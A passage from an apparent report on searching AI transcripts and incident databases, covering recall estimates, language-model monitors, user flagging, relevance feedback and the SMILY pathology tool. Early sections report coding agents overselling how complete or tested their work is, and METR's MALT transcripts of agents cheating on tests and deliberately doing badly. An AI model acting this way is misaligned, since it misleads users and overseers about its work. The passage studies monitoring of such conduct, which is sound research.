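| Transcripts read | Chance of finding none of the ten | Most that the search could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
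|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | About 990 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 98 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 28 | 26% |
| 26,000 | 5% | 9 | 53% |

A sample of 300 transcripts would almost certainly contain none of the ten that the search missed. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the overseer would have to read about 26,000, more than a quarter of the collection. In the other 5% of cases, the overseer would find none and wrongly conclude that the search had missed no more than nine.

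The limits on the number of missed transcripts are the same if the search found nothing relevant. If none of the 50 results and none of a sample of 3,000 transcripts were relevant, as many as 98 relevant transcripts could still exist. The overseer could fairly say that the behaviour is rare, but could not rule it out.

A language model could read a much larger sample than a person, but it would miss some relevant transcripts too. If it recognised only half of them, the upper limits on how many the search had missed would roughly double. It might also miss the same ones as the search, especially if both used similar models. Reading the transcripts ranked just below the top 50 would probably find more relevant ones than reading a sample would for the same effort, but it would not put an upper limit on how many ranked far lower.

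Comparing two methods can also expose missed cases. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning conversations were, then compared the ratings with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers. In a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations. Anthropic learned from the comparison where to look for the classifiers' mistakes, but could not use it to find harmful conversations that both methods had rated as safe.

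### A result close to zero

Transluce's study of coding agents shows how much the unread transcripts can matter. A language model read thousands of real sessions and looked for "overselling", in which an agent gives the user a false impression of how complete or well tested its work is. According to a chart in Transluce's post, the model found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce itself. Because the percentages are rounded, 0.1% could be anywhere from two to five sessions.

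Transluce worked hardest to prevent false alarms. Researchers spot-checked the severe cases and used a second model to generate arguments against each severe verdict. They also instructed the first model to treat a case as not severe if the evidence was unclear. These choices make the reported cases more trustworthy, but they can also cause the tool to miss more cases. The researchers compared the model's output with hand labels on a small set of transcripts but published no precision or recall figures. They found it harder to catch an agent that misled by leaving something out, because this required checking the whole transcript.

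Suppose Transluce read 300 of its own sessions that the model had cleared and found no severe overselling. As many as 34 other sessions could still contain it, which would make the true rate about ten times the published 0.1%. The real number may be far lower, but readers can't tell from the published rate without a check on what the model missed.

### Which outside tests are missing

Developers have access to private conversations, so they can run tests that outsiders cannot. Their tests also show which step of a process fails, as Anthropic's did for Clio's summaries. But developers choose the examples and criteria themselves, and often judge the results too. *CLIOPATRA* examines Clio from outside, but it tests whether private information leaks, not whether the clusters are accurate. Scout's published test comes from Scout's builders and their partners. NIST says its AI centre, which contributed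 to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, also helped shape Scout's features.

Outsiders could test Docent and Scout fairly easily, because users load their own transcripts into both. Material for such tests is starting to appear. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of human-reviewed agent transcripts, including examples of cheating on tests and of deliberately doing badly. METR built it because it was already using language models as monitors and had no reliable labels to test them against. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing model judges, whose verdicts can change with the wording of a prompt or favour longer answers.

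The MALT dataset includes behaviour that arose naturally and behaviour prompted by researchers. A tester could mix such examples into a large collection and count how many a search returns. If it returned 10 of 20, the estimated recall would be 50%, provided the added examples were about as hard to find as natural ones. Prompted examples may be more obvious, which would make the estimate too high.

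Collecting natural examples of rare behaviour takes a lot of reading. With 100 relevant transcripts, a tester could estimate a recall of around 50% to within about 10 percentage points. If the behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 transcripts, the tester would have to read about 500,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 examples. Finding them with a search tool would take less reading, but the test would then leave out the cases that the tool misses. Dubois and colleagues recommend including transcripts that a scanner did not flag, but list the right sample size as an open question.

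## Designs that let users flag and correct wrong matches

Finding naturally occurring search errors takes a lot of reading, but a database's users already do some of it. If they can report a wrong match with one click, the operators get examples of errors with almost no extra work. These reports cover only the pages people visit and the mistakes they notice, so they are more useful for fixing individual matches than for estimating how often the search is wrong.

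### The flag link

The AI Incident Database puts the link "Did our AI mess up? Flag the unrelated incidents" above the incidents matched by textual similarity, but not above those its editors chose. The page for Incident 951 lists the two groups separately, so readers can tell that an editor chose the complaint about unlicensed therapy and a program matched the incident about the court algorithm. The entries themselves look much the same, each with a title, a date and a number of reports, but no score or reason for the match.

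The link includes a warning that the program makes mistakes, but readers can use it to report only one kind. A reader who knows that Incident 826 belongs in the panel has no button for adding it. The page's "Seen something similar?" prompt is for submitting a variant, which is a new event, not for connecting two existing records.

It is unclear what a flag on the AI Incident Database changes or who reviews it. *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the introduction to the project's code on GitHub, explains where the site stores its data and how contributors propose code changes. A reviewer checks each change, and a third person can then merge it. Neither this document nor the editors' guide describes a similar procedure for flags. The code is open source, so a programmer could trace what happens after a click, but most readers have to decide whether to flag a match without knowing if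 anybody will look at the flag.

The AI Incident Database has a public list of "Flagged incidents", which its *Apps and Summaries* describes as incident reports that may have issues. Flagging a report is different from flagging a wrong link between two incidents. The page for Incident 951 doesn't show how many times its suggestions have been flagged. Publishing these counts would probably take little new software, because anyone can already query the site's data through a read-only interface.

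### The editors' rules for automated suggestions

Editors have clearer instructions than readers do. Atherton and McGregor warn them about automation bias, which in this work means trusting fetched text, generated summaries, suggested names or search results without checking the source. To avoid commission errors, editors must open the source, compare the text and verify every field that matters. Searching by hand for an existing record guards against omission errors, and that search should also cover likely aliases and, if available, a backup of the data.

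The strictest rules apply to a tool that merges duplicate names of companies, people and systems. It lists pairs of similar names, and editors can adjust how similar a pair must be to appear. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat the similarity score "as triage only" and never to merge two records based on it alone. Two spellings of one name can score high, but so can a parent company and its subsidiary, or a company and its product.

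Before merging two records, an editor opens both, compares the incidents they appear in and chooses which to keep. The program then replaces every reference to the deleted record with a reference to the kept one and redirects the deleted record's old address. Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. An editor who suspects a bad merge has to stop, preserve the affected records and ask for help, because repairing the damage may require recovering parts of the database.

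These rules do not cover the panel of similar incidents, where a wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reader's time but does much less harm than a wrong merge, which can alter dozens of incidents at once. Filing a report under the wrong incident because the two descriptions sound alike is closer to a bad merge, so editors should check just as carefully before they file.

Pages about companies and people also separate automatic links from links made by an editor. Each page automatically lists "related entities" that appear in the same incidents, and a frequently tagged organisation can have hundreds. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to infer ownership or partnership from this list.

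### Accept and reject buttons in commercial tools

Companies that run online services use similar tools during outages. *Finding related incidents*, a post by the software company incident.io, describes a program that builds a "fingerprint" of each incident from its summary, updates and other fields. The program updates the fingerprint as the incident develops and posts a message in the team's chat channel when it finds a match. Rootly makes a similar product that also lets responders rate the matches.

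| | AI Incident Database | incident.io | Rootly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a match | Flag link | Removes the message from the channel | "Not related" button |
| Confirming a match | Editors only | Links the two incidents | "Mark as related" button |
| Adding a missing match | Editors only | Search by name or number | Not described |
| Effect on later suggestions | Not described | Not described | Tunes suggestions for the same team |

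Of the three, only Rootly says in its documentation that feedback changes later suggestions, though it does not explain how. The feedback affects only the team that gave it, which makes sense because a bank and a games company may disagree about which outages are alike. This also stops one customer's careless ratings from spoiling another's results. In a public database, by contrast, all readers share one panel, so one person's flag could change what everyone sees.

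Incident responders are also better placed to judge a match than visitors to the AI Incident Database, who may know neither incident well. Responders know the current outage well, and incident.io shows them the old incident's final summary and a link to any written review. They can also invite the person who led the earlier response, who may know whether the causes match. The companies describe features their designers thought useful but give no error rates, so their descriptions don't show whether users reject the right matches.

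### Moving a query away from a wrong result

Relevance feedback uses people's judgments of results to change a later ranking. The standard method is Rocchio's formula, which dates from the early years of computer search. It replaces the query's embedding q with a new one:

q′ = αq + β × (average of the relevant results) − γ × (average of the irrelevant results)

The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Adding the relevant results moves the query towards them, and subtracting the irrelevant ones moves it away.

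This example uses invented two-dimensional embeddings. The query is a report about chatbots posing as therapists, at (4, 3). A reader flags the court algorithm and marks nothing as relevant, so β has no effect. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the new query is (4 − 2.5, 3 − 0), or (1.5, 3).

| Record | Embedding | Cosine before the flag | Cosine after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that misjudged patients' suicide risk | (4.8, 1.4) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
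| Court algorithm (flagged) | (5, 0) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot that harmed a teenager | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The flag moves the court algorithm to last place and the other chatbot from last to first. It also drops the app from first to second, even though the app is also useful to this reader, only because the app's embedding is close to the court algorithm's.

A smaller γ causes less of this damage but may not correct the error. With γ = 0.15, the court algorithm would score 0.73 and the chatbot 0.68, so the wrong result would still rank higher. In this example, γ must exceed 0.2 for one flag to reverse their order.

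The AI Incident Database could try this without changing its neural network. Broce and colleagues described two functions in the 2022 tool, one that takes a text and one that takes an embedding. A program could calculate q′ and send it to the second function, which would return a new list of incidents.

### Hiding a pair, changing a ranking or retraining

The simplest response to a flag is to hide that pair of incidents. Nothing else changes, so a mistaken flag does little harm and an editor can easily reverse it. But if the panel has a fixed number of places, the next record on the list moves up, and it may also be irrelevant. With 1,200 incidents and three suggestions each, there are 3,600 places to fill. If half the suggestions are wrong and each replacement is also wrong half the time, readers would have to flag an average of one record per place, or 3,600 in total, before every place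 held a relevant record. If an incident has nothing similar in the database, no amount of flagging would fill its panel with relevant records.

With Rocchio's formula, one flag can improve a whole list, but only on the page where the reader made the flag. The court algorithm would still appear on every other page where it does not belong. If readers flag the same record on many unrelated pages, it may be a hub, and the operators can correct its scores everywhere.

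Retraining the network can change every page. The flags would supply pairs of texts whose embeddings should be further apart, and the editors' choices would supply pairs that should be closer together. Retraining could make any panel worse, so the operators would need to test the new network on pairs kept out of training. They would also have to recalculate every report's embedding.

A few dozen flags would be a poor basis for retraining a network, especially if most of them concerned obvious mistakes. Flagging a match between a court algorithm and a chatbot therapist would do little to help the network distinguish two Tesla crashes. The network may already rate the algorithm and the therapist as dissimilar, and have matched them only because the data contained nothing closer.

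If the AI Incident Database's panel relies on an outdated set of embeddings, none of these responses would add the missing incidents, and the operators would have to update the set. Rootly says that new incidents in its product become available for matching within minutes.

### What 30 flags reveal about 1,000 errors

Suppose 1,000 of the 3,600 links are wrong and readers flag 30 of them. An operator who treated every unflagged link as correct would estimate an error rate of 0.8% (30/3,600), when the true rate is 28%.

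A wrong link gets a flag only if somebody sees it, notices the mistake and bothers to report it. If users see 30% of wrong links, notice the mistake in half of those and report 20% of the mistakes they notice, they flag 3% of wrong links, or 30 out of 1,000. Many other combinations of rates also give 3%, so the operator cannot work out from the number of flags how many of the other 970 links went unseen, were mistaken for correct ones or seemed too trivial to report.

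A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose two editors judge 300 of the 3,600 links, chosen at random whether or not anyone has flagged them, and find that 83 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 28%, and the true rate is probably between 23% and 33%, or about 820 to 1,170 wrong links. At two minutes per link, each editor would need ten hours. A sample of 100 would take each editor a little over three hours and give a margin of about nine percentage points, still enough to rule out an error rate of 0.8%.

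Flag counts can also be a misleading measure of progress, because people report obvious errors more often than subtle ones. In the next example, readers flag 4.5% of obvious errors and 0.75% of subtle ones, and a new search method removes two-thirds of the obvious errors.

| | Wrong links before | Flags before | Wrong links after | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 600 | 27 | 200 | 9 |
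| Subtle errors | 400 | 3 | 400 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 600 | 12 |

Flags have fallen by 60% but errors by only 40%, and two-thirds of the remaining errors are subtle. A drop in visitors would also reduce flags, even if the search had not changed. To compare one month with another, operators should at least record how often each link appeared on a reader's screen and which version of the search produced it.

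How strongly a lack of flags suggests that a link is correct depends on how many people have seen it and how likely they are to flag a mistake. Suppose a link has a 50% chance of being wrong, and one reader in 1,000 would flag it if it were. If 500 people see it and nobody flags it, the chance that it is wrong falls only to 38%. If 5,000 people see it and nobody flags it, the chance falls below 1%. But if the mistake is so subtle that only one reader in 100,000 would flag it, the chance is still 49% after 5,000 people have seen it without flagging it.

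The manual links in incident.io are more helpful than flags for identifying relevant incidents that the panel never showed, because each link that the software had not suggested is a missed match. But the links include only matches that somebody knew about. To estimate recall, editors of the AI Incident Database could pick incidents at random, search by hand for related records, and check how many of these appear in the panel.

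### Mistaken and malicious flags

Some flags will be wrong, partly because users mean different things by "unrelated". A reader may flag a similar accident because it is a different event, although a risk officer would find it useful.

When most links are correct, even a low rate of mistaken flags matters. Suppose readers flag 3% of the 1,000 wrong links and 0.5% of the 2,600 correct ones. They produce 30 correct flags and 13 mistaken ones, so about 30% of the flags are mistaken. If a better search replaces 800 of the wrong links with correct ones, the same flagging rates produce six correct flags and 17 mistaken ones. A system that automatically hid every flagged link would then remove mostly correct links.

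Waiting for two flags on the same link would not help a database with so few flags. If each of the 1,000 wrong links were equally likely to be flagged, the expected number with two flags would be less than one. An editor could check all 43 flags in about an hour and a half, at two minutes each, and would catch most of the mistaken ones.

An editor's check also offers some protection against people with an interest in the result. A company might flag a link between its latest accident and an earlier, more serious one. If flags took effect automatically, one employee could remove the link from a public page. A safer design would keep the link until an editor had reviewed the flag, and would record the flag, the decision and the reason. A burst of flags against incidents involving one company would then be easy to spot. Atherton and McGregor already ask editors to correct errors openly and not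 to change an incident's scope without leaving a note.

Asking readers for a reason would make flags easier to interpret. A short menu could separate "not the same event" from "nothing useful in common", for example. But extra work discourages corrections, as it did in the annotation experiment, so the menu should probably be optional.

### Letting experts refine a search

A flag records a rejection but not what the user wanted instead. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, tested a search tool that lets users ask for a particular kind of similarity. The tool, SMILY, helps pathologists compare a tissue sample with images from past patients whose diagnoses are known. It turns each image into an embedding of 128 numbers and shows about 15 of the nearest matches per page. Pathologists can refine the results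 in three ways:

- cropping the image to the part that matters
- picking good results, whose average embedding becomes the new query
- moving a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands

Picking good results is a special case of Rocchio's formula with α and γ set to 0 and β set to 1, so it discards the original query. Cai and colleagues chose this because pathologists found results easier to interpret when the results stayed close to the chosen examples.

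To make the sliders, two pathologists labelled 100 images as showing or lacking each feature. A simple classifier then found a boundary between the embeddings of images with and without the feature. The direction at right angles to this boundary leads towards images that show more of the feature. Moving the slider to 0.5 adds half of that direction to the query. Twenty labels gave nearly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

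Cai and colleagues first checked whether the controls worked. Pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the desired feature appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Control | Rating without refinement | Rating with refinement | Cases with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Picking examples | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
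| Slider | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

Picking examples reduced the desired feature in 7% of cases. In some of these, the first results contained no good examples to pick, and in others the chosen images also had features the pathologist did not want. One user kept choosing images that shared an irrelevant feature with the original, and made progress only after switching to a slider. Readers of an incident page have the same problem when all three suggestions are wrong, because they can reject the suggestions but have nothing better to choose.

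Pathologists who used the slider to ask for fewer fused glands expected to see separate glands, but sometimes got images with no glands at all. Cai and colleagues fixed this by training the slider on examples of the opposite feature. A flag is ambiguous in the same way, because a user who rejects the court algorithm as a match might want another chatbot, another death or another case of software posing as a professional.

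In the main trial, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images that other pathologists had disagreed about, using SMILY for three and an ordinary ranked list for the other three. They rated the images SMILY found as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and said SMILY took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). All 12 preferred SMILY, but their diagnoses were not measurably more accurate with it. With only 36 diagnoses per interface, the trial could easily have missed a small improvement or decline.

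Pathologists also trusted SMILY more, rating its capability at 6.0, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary list, although both found results by image similarity. More trust is welcome if it keeps people from abandoning a useful tool after one bad result, but it may also make them check less. Some pathologists did use the controls to check the algorithm, testing how it responded and working out whether a strange result was its mistake or their own.

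A round of picking examples took a median of 86 seconds, and pathologists usually picked only about two images, while a round with the sliders took 15 seconds. Picking examples would probably take longer in an incident database, because a person can judge an image at a glance but has to read a report. Sliders for "same system", "same cause" and "same harm" might therefore suit editors better. They are untested on incident reports, however, and a network that barely represents causes could not support a useful "same cause" slider.

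### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Another approach is to make people think before they accept a suggestion, for example by showing it only after they give their own answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than showing an explanation with each recommendation.

The study also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The pathologists in Cai's study liked SMILY much better than the ordinary list but were not measurably more accurate with it. The two studies are a good reason not to judge a design by user satisfaction alone.

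The benefit was also larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. In a public database, the careless readers who most need the prompts might benefit least from them.

Giving an early verdict can also make people stubborn, as it did the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*. An editor who has already answered "new event" might then reject a correct duplicate match.

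A better prompt might ask for facts instead of a verdict. Before opening the list of candidates, the editor would note the date, place, company and system from the new report, then compare each candidate with these notes. The Mayfield case offers some support for this, because the examiner marked the false points only after he had seen Mayfield's print. The notes would take perhaps 30 seconds per submission, or 50 minutes for 100, and editors need most of this information for the record anyway.

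### Making a suggestion quicker to check

Explanations have mixed effects on overreliance, but they can help when they make an answer easier to check. Suppose a reader thinks a suggested incident has a 30% chance of being irrelevant, and that relying on an irrelevant one would waste 20 minutes. The expected loss is six minutes, so checking is not worthwhile if it means spending ten minutes reading both sets of reports. It would be worthwhile if the page highlighted the sentences behind the match and the check took one minute.

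The AI Incident Database's editors already record the developer, the system and the harmed parties for each incident, which is much of what such an explanation needs. The panel could list which of these details two incidents share. The list would probably be empty for the court algorithm on the page about chatbot therapists. Explanations written by a language model would be riskier, because it can produce a plausible reason for almost any pair. Rootly deals with a similar problem by labelling as inference anything that goes beyond a team's own records.

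### Showing fewer suggestions, or none

A minimum score lets the program leave places empty. The audited sample of 300 links can be useful for choosing that score, since the editors have already judged every link in it. The figures below are invented.

| Minimum score | Relevant links shown | Wrong links shown | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 83 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 110 | 8 | 93% |

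A cutoff of 0.80 removes 43 wrong links and 27 relevant ones. Raising it to 0.90 removes another 32 wrong links, but also 80 more relevant ones. If each wrong link wastes a minute, the lower cutoff is worthwhile as long as losing a relevant link sets the reader back less than about 1.6 minutes. Raising it to 0.90 is worthwhile only if the loss sets the reader back less than 24 seconds. Missing a precedent could set a safety team back far more than that, so a strict cutoff makes sense only if wrong suggestions are driving readers away from the panel.

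Rootly's product makes this kind of choice. The company says similar wording alone is not enough for a match, and warns that "weak metadata" can keep a real match "below the bar". This probably affects new incidents most, because their first reports often leave out the cause or the system's name. An operator also has to choose the cutoff again after changing the network, since a score of 0.80 may mean something quite different in another network.

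An empty panel also needs an explanation, because readers of a page like the one for Incident 1424 might otherwise conclude that no similar incident has ever happened. A better design would state that no record reached the minimum score, give the date of the newest incident the search covered, and link to a keyword search.
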